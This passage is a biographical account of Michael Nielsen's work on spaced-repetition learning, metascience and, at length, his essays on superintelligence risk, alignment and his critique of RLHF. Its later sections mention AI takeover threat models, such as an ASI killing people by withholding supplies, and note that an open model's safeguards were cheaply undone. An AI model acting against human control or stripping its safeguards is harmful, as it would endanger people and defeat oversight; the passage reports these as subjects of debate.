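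Nielsen was also training his own memory with Anki, a flashcard program that shows each card again after a growing interval. In *Augmenting Long-term Memory* (2018), he describes using it to read research papers in unfamiliar fields, starting with cards for the simplest facts and making harder ones on each rereading. He estimated that a card takes less than ten minutes of review over many years, so he made one whenever a fact seemed worth ten minutes of his future time. He defends the practice against the common criticism that it is rote learning, on the grounds that someone who has to keep looking up the basic terms has little attention left for the argument.

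### Quantum Country

In March 2019, Nielsen and Andy Matuschak, a software designer who had worked at Apple and Khan Academy, released Quantum Country, an online introduction to quantum computing. They built flashcards into the text because most people who might benefit from flashcards never make any, and beginners tend to make bad ones. The review questions return at growing intervals so that readers remember what they read. Nielsen and Matuschak called this format a mnemonic medium.

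They chose quantum computing because Nielsen could write about it with hardly any thought. He calls the prose "almost automatic writing" and says nearly all the creative work went into the format. The subject also suited the test because newcomers have to learn a lot of unfamiliar notation at once.

The first essay has 112 questions. Every few pages the reader meets a handful of them, tries to answer each from memory, reveals the answer and marks it as remembered or forgotten. A question might ask what condition the weights α and β of a qubit must satisfy (|α|² + |β|² = 1). A reader who remembers that every time would see the question on roughly this schedule:

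| Review | Wait since the previous one | Time since reading |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 days | 5 days |
| Second | 2 weeks | 19 days |
| Third | 1 month | 7 weeks |
| Fourth | 2 months | 3½ months |
| Fifth | 4 months | 7½ months |

Five reviews of a few seconds each cover more than half a year. If the reader forgets, the question comes back sooner. The method relies on a finding that psychologists have replicated since the nineteenth century: people remember material longer when they space out their practice, especially when they have to retrieve the answer themselves.

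Matuschak and Nielsen reported early results in *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* (2019). About seven months after the release, 195 readers had shown they could still answer at least 80% of the first essay's questions after a month without seeing them. Few people could do that after reading a technical essay once. But these 195 were the readers who had kept coming back, and people that keen might have remembered more than most without any help, so their results are weak evidence of how much an average visitor retained.

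Recall data also can't show that readers understood the subject. A reader may state the condition on α and β correctly and still be unable to use it to find the chance of measuring 1. After enough repetitions, a reader may recognize the wording of a question and give the answer without thinking about what it means. To test understanding, Matuschak and Nielsen would have had to give readers unfamiliar problems and compare their results with those of similar readers who had no reviews.

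Matuschak kept developing the idea after Nielsen turned to other work. He built Orbit, an open-source system that lets other authors put such questions in their own texts, and wrote a long guide to composing them, because the format depends heavily on the quality of the questions. He later became more critical of the original design. In a 2024 talk, *How might we learn?*, he argued that memory practice is too detached from what the learner wants to do, and that fixed questions produce brittle knowledge. He proposed practice that changes its wording, becomes harder over time and draws on the learner's own projects, with AI generating much of it. This would address the problem of readers recognizing a question's wording, but it would also make their results harder to compare, since they would no longer be answering the same questions.

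### Less bang for the buck

Nielsen also worked on metascience in these years. In November 2018 he and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* in *The Atlantic*. Science had far more people and money than a century earlier, and they asked whether its best discoveries had improved to match.

They showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important, for instance the discovery of the neutron or of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. In physics, 93 researchers from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs. Each decade's score was the probability that the judges preferred one of its discoveries to one from another decade. The survey covered discoveries only through the 1980s, because too few later ones had won prizes.

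Physics did best from the 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists developed quantum mechanics, and then declined. Chemistry and medicine improved slightly. Collison and Nielsen concluded that the rate of major breakthroughs across the three fields had stayed roughly constant while the effort behind them had grown enormously, so each dollar or scientist now produced much less.

One weakness is the choice of Nobel prizes, which leave out most of computer science. If talented people moved into new fields over the century, counting only the old fields would make science look stagnant. The judges also tend to favor older discoveries. Physicists learn about the neutron as students and use it throughout their careers, while the importance of a discovery from the 1980s may not yet be clear. These biases could explain some of the decline in physics. They threaten the conclusion about cost less, because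 spending has grown so much that recent discoveries would have to be many times better than the judges thought to keep up.

But the survey can't identify the cause. Perhaps the easy discoveries are gone, in which case science would cost more even if its institutions worked well. Collison and Nielsen thought institutions might be part of the problem, and that the question was urgent enough for scientists and funders to study seriously.

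### "A Vision of Metascience"

Around 2021 Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu, an AI entrepreneur, began what they expected to be a short essay on science funding. It took 18 months and thousands of hours, and *A Vision of Metascience* came out in October 2022 at nearly 40,000 words. By then Nielsen and Qiu were asking a different question, whether science could learn to improve its own institutions. Nielsen told Zuegel that science is very good at replacing its ideas but changes its institutions only slowly.

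Nielsen gives the example of the panel system that the US National Institutes of Health uses to award grants. It has changed little in decades, and he says that nobody he has talked to about it, including some people nominally in charge, thinks it is perfect. Such systems persist partly because established researchers judge their rivals. Nielsen compares this to letting employees of Blockbuster, the video rental chain, conduct performance reviews at Netflix. Companies can compete for years without each other's approval, but a scientist with an unpopular approach needs good reviews from people who reject it.

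Citation counts don't solve the problem, because they favour large collaborations and fashionable topics and make someone who is alone in a field look unproductive. He also argues that important ideas often seem implausible at first, such as Lynn Margulis's proposal that parts of complex cells had once been independent bacteria. A system that ranks everything will therefore tend to discard some of the best work.

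Nielsen and Qiu call for people to invent new institutions as designers invent products, and they sketch many examples. In one, "fund-by-variance", a funder favours proposals that divide reviewers. Suppose four reviewers each give one proposal 7 out of 10, and give another 10, 10, 1 and 1. An ordinary panel would pick the first for its higher average, 7 against 5.5, but a funder using fund-by-variance would pick the second, on the theory that a project some experts love and others hate is more likely to be exceptional. Such a project may also just be bad, so the funder would have to accept many failures.

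Another sketch, "tenure insurance", is for young academics who avoid risky research because a failure could end their careers. They would pay a regular premium and receive a large sum if their university refused them tenure. As with other insurance, the people most likely to buy it are those who already expect to fail, and being insured might make some of them work less hard.

Nielsen and Qiu stress the role of what they call metascience entrepreneurs, who build a new practice and persuade a field to adopt it, because good designs are not enough if nobody with power wants them. Their model is the psychologist Brian Nosek, whose Center for Open Science helped organize attempts to repeat published experiments. In 2015 a collaboration he led reported its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. About 97% of the originals had found statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions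 did. This put pressure on psychologists to change how they worked, and many journals now accept some studies for publication before anyone knows the results.

Some funders were trying related ideas before the essay appeared. New Zealand's Health Research Council rejects unsound proposals and then chooses among the rest by lottery, and the Danish Villum Foundation gives each reviewer a "golden ticket" that can fund one proposal whatever the others think. In 2024, after the essay, Britain set up a government Metascience Unit to pay for experiments in how to run research. The unit also fits the essay's programme, but the timing alone is not enough to credit Nielsen and Qiu with it.

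Experiments of this kind may take a long time to settle anything. Nielsen and Qiu had explained why in a February 2022 essay, *The trouble in comparing different approaches to science funding*, which is summarized in *Projects timeline*. A few exceptional discoveries account for most of the value of research, so one lucky project may determine whether a funder with hundreds of grants looks better or worse than another. Past performance is also a poor guide to the future, and a new scheme attracts different applicants from the old one. A funder that tried fund-by-variance for five years and found nothing remarkable would still not know whether the idea had failed.

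## Writing on superintelligence and moral imagination, 2022–2026

Nielsen's worries about AI go back to the years when he was building tools for thought. In *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), he recalls taking part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then declining any further involvement and stopping his work on neural networks. Existential risk was only part of his reason, since he thought then that the danger was probably a long way off. In 2018 he shared a house with Alec Radford and John Schulman of OpenAI and saw Radford invent GPT-2, a forerunner of the language models behind ChatGPT. He found the work exciting but suspected that its long-run effects might be terrible. He occasionally joined small AI projects, but found that he couldn't work well on something he had such mixed feelings about.

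His unease grew into what he calls a personal crisis, which he describes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024). When he left physics, he still believed that helping science was good. He came to doubt this because science itself seemed to be the source of the danger, with AI only the most urgent case. He considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist, and taking his neural networks book offline, but decided against these because they seemed "short-sighted and reflexive" when he had not yet investigated the question deeply.

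### Effective altruism

In June 2022 Nielsen published *Notes on Effective Altruism*, about a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. Many give a large share of their income to charities that save lives cheaply. Some of his friends belonged to the movement, and one had given a kidney to a stranger after reading that the risk of dying in surgery was about 1 in 3,000. Nielsen wanted to understand why he admired these people but found their way of thinking so foreign.

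Nielsen admires effective altruism most for its "moral pioneers", people who think of a new way to act well and then do it, so that others can follow. One is Zell Kravinsky, an investor who gave away almost all of a $45 million fortune and then a kidney. Kravinsky put the risk of dying from the donation at 1 in 4,000 and reasoned that keeping the kidney would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. Nielsen also likes how well the movement absorbs criticism. Someone who says that malaria nets are a poor use of money is arguing about how to do the most good, which its members do all the time. He calls this "EA judo", though he warns that it can hide deeper problems.

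Nielsen's main complaint about effective altruism is that "do the most good" has no natural limit. Julia Wise, an early member of the movement, used to ask herself in shops whether she needed ice cream as much as a poor woman needed a vaccine for her child. For a time she thought it would be immoral to have children. Members cope by adding exceptions, such as a fixed budget for themselves, often on the grounds that happy people do more good. Nielsen rejects that reasoning because he thinks parents should care for their children whether or not it makes them more useful to the world. He also denies that all good things can be added up on one scale, and he thinks the movement undervalues work whose worth nobody can yet see.

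A weaker principle, such as giving 10% and trying to do some good, avoids the misery. But Nielsen quotes the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's objection that every decent person already accepts it. He replies that the movement has at least built institutions around the idea. He admits he has no life philosophy to offer in its place.

In the same notes he approved of work on existential risk in general but wrote that he had a low opinion of most work on AI safety. He left that subject for separate notes, and he explained much of his objection in essays over the next four years.

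### Why the evidence is weak

In 2023 Nielsen set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about the existential risk from artificial superintelligence (ASI), but it took him several months. He uses the term ASI to mean a system that can rapidly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks far better than an intelligent human. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) is written as an imaginary interview, distilled from his conversations with many people.

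Nielsen gave three reasons why strong evidence for the risk is hard to present, which he called persuasion paradoxes. Sceptics naturally ask for a detailed account of how ASI could destroy humanity. But if people can already describe a method in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence, so it is weak evidence of a danger specific to ASI. A convincing argument would also make people act to prevent the disaster, and the prediction would then fail. Finally, anyone who worked out a convincing method would have good reason to keep it secret.

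These paradoxes explain why the evidence would be thin if the danger were real, but they can't show that it is real, because the evidence would also be thin if there were no danger. Nielsen accepts that people may reasonably ask for more, since Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein could say which materials would undergo fission and why when they warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. He suspects that most people fall back on intuitions from their training. Physicists and chemists have learned how much power can be hidden in matter, while economists mostly haven't, though physicists often have poor intuitions about economics.

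### Recipes for ruin

Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test of 1954, is an example of such hidden power. Its designers were capable people, but they expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb, which they had thought inert, added to the explosion. While working at Los Alamos in the late 1990s, Nielsen sometimes had lunch with Stirling Colgate, who had run the test's 3,000-person diagnostic team.

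He argues that a deep understanding of nature is always "dual use", serving both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and also to nuclear weapons. Scientists could not have learned only the beneficial half, because knowing how to control a system usually means knowing how to make it either better or worse. Nielsen calls this a heuristic. He thinks that whether understanding brings more good than harm is an empirical question about the universe, which logic can't settle.

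The worst possibility is what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap and easily followed method by which one person or a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nuclear weapons don't qualify, because the material for them is scarce and governments guard it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already given the name "vulnerable world hypothesis" to the idea that such technologies exist. Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since that changes with its technology and institutions. He thinks people will probably discover a recipe for ruin eventually if present institutions continue, and that ASI would make this happen much sooner. In December 2024 his "weakly-held guess" was that ASI was most likely one to three decades away.

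This last step assumes that a lack of intelligence is the main limit on science. Some critics reply that scientists also have to wait for experiments and observations, so even a large number of superintelligent researchers might help surprisingly little. Nielsen agrees that some delays would remain but expects ASI to remove many others, partly because robots could gather data faster than people do.

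He also considers what he calls the best sceptical reply, which is that people have always dealt with new dangers as they appeared. The Montreal Protocol, for example, dealt with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nielsen thinks this works well at ordinary speeds. To show why it might fail, he imagines technology moving 100 times faster while institutions don't speed up. All the technological problems of the twentieth century, from the hydrogen bomb to acid rain and climate change, would then have arrived in 1901. An equally hard set would have come in 1902, and another in 1903. He believes such a world would eventually have collapsed.

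### Matches and fire codes

Most people who worry about ASI fear losing control of it, and many of them work on technical alignment, which aims to make AI systems controllable and get them to do what their users or makers intend. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) treats loss of control as one case of a wider problem, because even a perfectly obedient ASI could do enormous damage if it obeyed a dictator or a doomsday cult.

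He also expects alignment to be unstable. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas people have to agree on which truths are too dangerous for a system to reveal. Armies, open-source groups and companies will disagree about which truths those are. They can also reuse the methods behind a safe system to build a less safe one. Researchers have already undone the safeguards of an open language model for a few hundred dollars.

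Nielsen compares this to trying to make matches safe. Societies make the rest of the world harder to burn instead of putting guardrails on matches. In 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety, including fire-resistant materials, building codes, and systems for detecting and responding to fires. He calls this kind of work external alignment. It is slower and more expensive than technical alignment, and companies have less reason to pay for it.

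Companies pay for safety when customers notice the harm quickly. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years, partly because crashes are costly for the industry. Markets provide too little safety when the harm comes late, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Nielsen thinks most technical alignment is a kind of safety that the market supplies by itself. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned racial slurs from Twitter users and embarrassed the company, and such failures encouraged AI companies to develop methods for making chatbots behave. Those methods make the products easier to sell, and the extra money speeds up the race towards ASI. He therefore thinks technical alignment may bring the larger danger sooner, even though it reduces a smaller one.

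The comparison with fire gives some hope, since $300 billion was only about 2% of American output and people live comfortably with matches. But cities wrote many of their fire codes after large fires. People couldn't learn from a disaster that killed everyone, so they would have to build defences against a recipe for ruin before anyone used it, and perhaps before anyone knew what it was.

Nielsen therefore wants to redefine the alignment problem. He thinks a civilization's task is to keep producing enough safety to survive and flourish without giving up humane values. It can't do this once and for all, because each new technology brings new threats. Even a society of machines that had replaced humanity would face the same problem. He also doesn't think people can escape it by enhancing their brains, as Astera's co-founder Jed McCaleb has advocated. In his talk at Astera in January 2026, Nielsen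 said it wasn't clear to him whether enhancement would make the underlying problem better or worse.

### The case for technical alignment

The clearest test of Nielsen's argument is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Nielsen argues that RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, and that its success helped set off the race to build ASI.

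Christiano defended the research in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers needed to get a simple method working before they could study harder alignment problems, and that companies would soon have adopted something similar. He also argued that holding the method back might have led people to underestimate what AI could do, making later progress more sudden. Nielsen calls the essay "thoughtful but unconvincing". He expects the pattern to repeat, with each better method keeping more powerful systems acceptable to the public while dangerous capabilities build up inside them.

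This doesn't fully answer Christiano's point that others would have done the work, and Nielsen's own theory strengthens that point. If the market pays for technical alignment, a company can usually replace a researcher who refuses to do it, so the refusal changes little. That makes it hard to justify Nielsen's harshest charge, that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely. He calls this a very strong statement and says he desperately hopes he is wrong. The charge better fits people who invent a method before companies know they want it. Christiano was one of them, although he also had the best claim to be doing basic research.

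Technical alignment has a stronger argument in its favor than the record of one method. An ASI that ran factories, power stations and food supplies could kill people by withholding what they need, without discovering any new technology. Preventing that would matter even if no recipes for ruin existed. People who want to use AI to find and block dangerous technologies also need AI that follows their instructions, and a controllable ASI could be told not to develop such technologies.

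Nielsen replies that this last idea works only if nobody else builds an ASI with different instructions. To guarantee that, one organization would need something like totalitarian power. He doesn't oppose alignment as such. He compares it to a swimmer's arm strength, which is necessary, though a swimmer who trains only for strength won't reach the Olympics. He proposes judging any piece of safety work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds up defences and good government elsewhere. This resembles his 2007 case for open science, when he also wanted to add to work that few others were doing.

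He is much less sure what that work should be. In 2025 he answered the question of what people should do instead with "I wish I knew." In 2026 he still had no "grand program" to offer, and he said nobody else was close to having one. His most developed idea concerns surveillance, which has helped make fire, flying and nuclear material safer but gives power to whoever does the watching. He wants systems whose design protects the people being watched, so that they don't have to trust the authorities. For instance, cryptographic methods might let nuclear inspectors check a warhead without learning how it works. He says current knowledge isn't enough to build such protection into surveillance in general.

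Nielsen says his argument has had little effect at the leading AI companies, but some writers outside them have been more receptive. *Alignment is confinement* (interfluidity, 2025), a response to the April essay, calls it "excellent". *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) mostly agrees with him but objects to the contrast between safety that markets supply and safety that they don't. Airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes partly because governments certify aircraft, investigate accidents and make companies pay for harm they could have prevented. The objection is good, and it suggests a remedy Nielsen says little about. If laws made AI companies bear more of the cost of distant or shared harms, the market would supply more of the safety he says is missing.

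### Taking the book down

On 27 November 2026 Nielsen took down *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, which had been free online for 13 years, and removed its code from GitHub. In the note that replaced the book, he wrote that he didn't want to help train people, "even in a very small way", for work at the leading AI companies, which he accused of "knowingly endangering all of humanity". When he wrote the book, he expected human-level AI to be many decades away. He now thinks he underestimated the money that would flow into AI by a factor of perhaps 1,000, and that the money brought powerful systems forward by 15 to 20 years, according to Winer (2026), in *Michael Nielsen takes down his free AI textbook after 13 years*.

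In the note, Nielsen also addresses the usual defence of people who work at these companies while believing that AI might kill everyone. If the chance is 10%, with about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 800 million. If somebody will build the technology anyway, and a more careful company can cut the chance to 9%, working there saves 80 million lives in expectation. Nielsen finds the argument "horrific" but grants that it is somewhat plausible on the surface.

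The calculation depends on whether the company lowers the risk. If it speeds up the race and raises the risk to 11%, the same calculation gives 80 million more deaths, and nobody can measure a change of one percentage point either way. Nielsen therefore puts the burden of proof on the companies, and he is certain that an independent jury would not believe them. His main example is Anthropic, which in 2026 dropped a 2023 pledge to pause if it couldn't guarantee safety. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Nielsen says that similar criticisms apply to OpenAI. A company that breaks its promises could still be safer than its rivals, but it has weaker evidence to offer a jury.

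Taking the book down will not stop many people from learning the subject. Its licence lets anyone share it for non-commercial purposes, and the next morning GitHub listed 7,118 copies of the code made by other users. Nielsen writes that his views had changed, but doesn't say why a step he had thought short-sighted in 2024 now seemed right. One plausible reason is that he had since done the investigation he said he lacked, and the companies had moved faster than he expected.

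Another may lie in the two physicists he had called heroes in his January talk. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when it became clear that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb, though he knew that leaving wouldn't stop the Allies from building one. He later co-founded the Pugwash conferences, which helped bring about nuclear treaties. John Wheeler, whose brother died in battle in Italy in 1944, regretted that the bomb hadn't come sooner. Nielsen admired the moral imagination of both and thought Rotblat was right, though he wasn't completely certain. He also admitted that he was still tempted to work on ASI himself, because it would be fun and lucrative and might even be the only way to help create a good future. He expressed much less doubt in the November note.

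The news drew more than 300 comments on the technology forum Hacker News within a day. The user nescio13 called the step "a bit late in the day" but thought Nielsen had correctly identified the problem, which is that the companies leave everyone else no time to learn how to defend themselves. In the same post, nescio13 was more hopeful than Nielsen about his imagined 1901, since countries did handle several of the century's dangers at once, across political divides.

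### Work in 2026

Besides writing about ASI, Nielsen spends much of his time on the relationship between science, art and religion, according to his homepage. In 2026 he published *Developing creative identity* in March, notes on *How God Becomes Real* by the anthropologist T. M. Luhrmann in May, and *The Unimagined Good* in July. He also gave Dwarkesh Patel an interview and has begun recording long conversations for his Good Conversation Project.

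His homepage still lists him as a research fellow at Astera. It is more recent than the Astera page that lists him as emeritus, so it is probably more accurate, but he may not have updated it.
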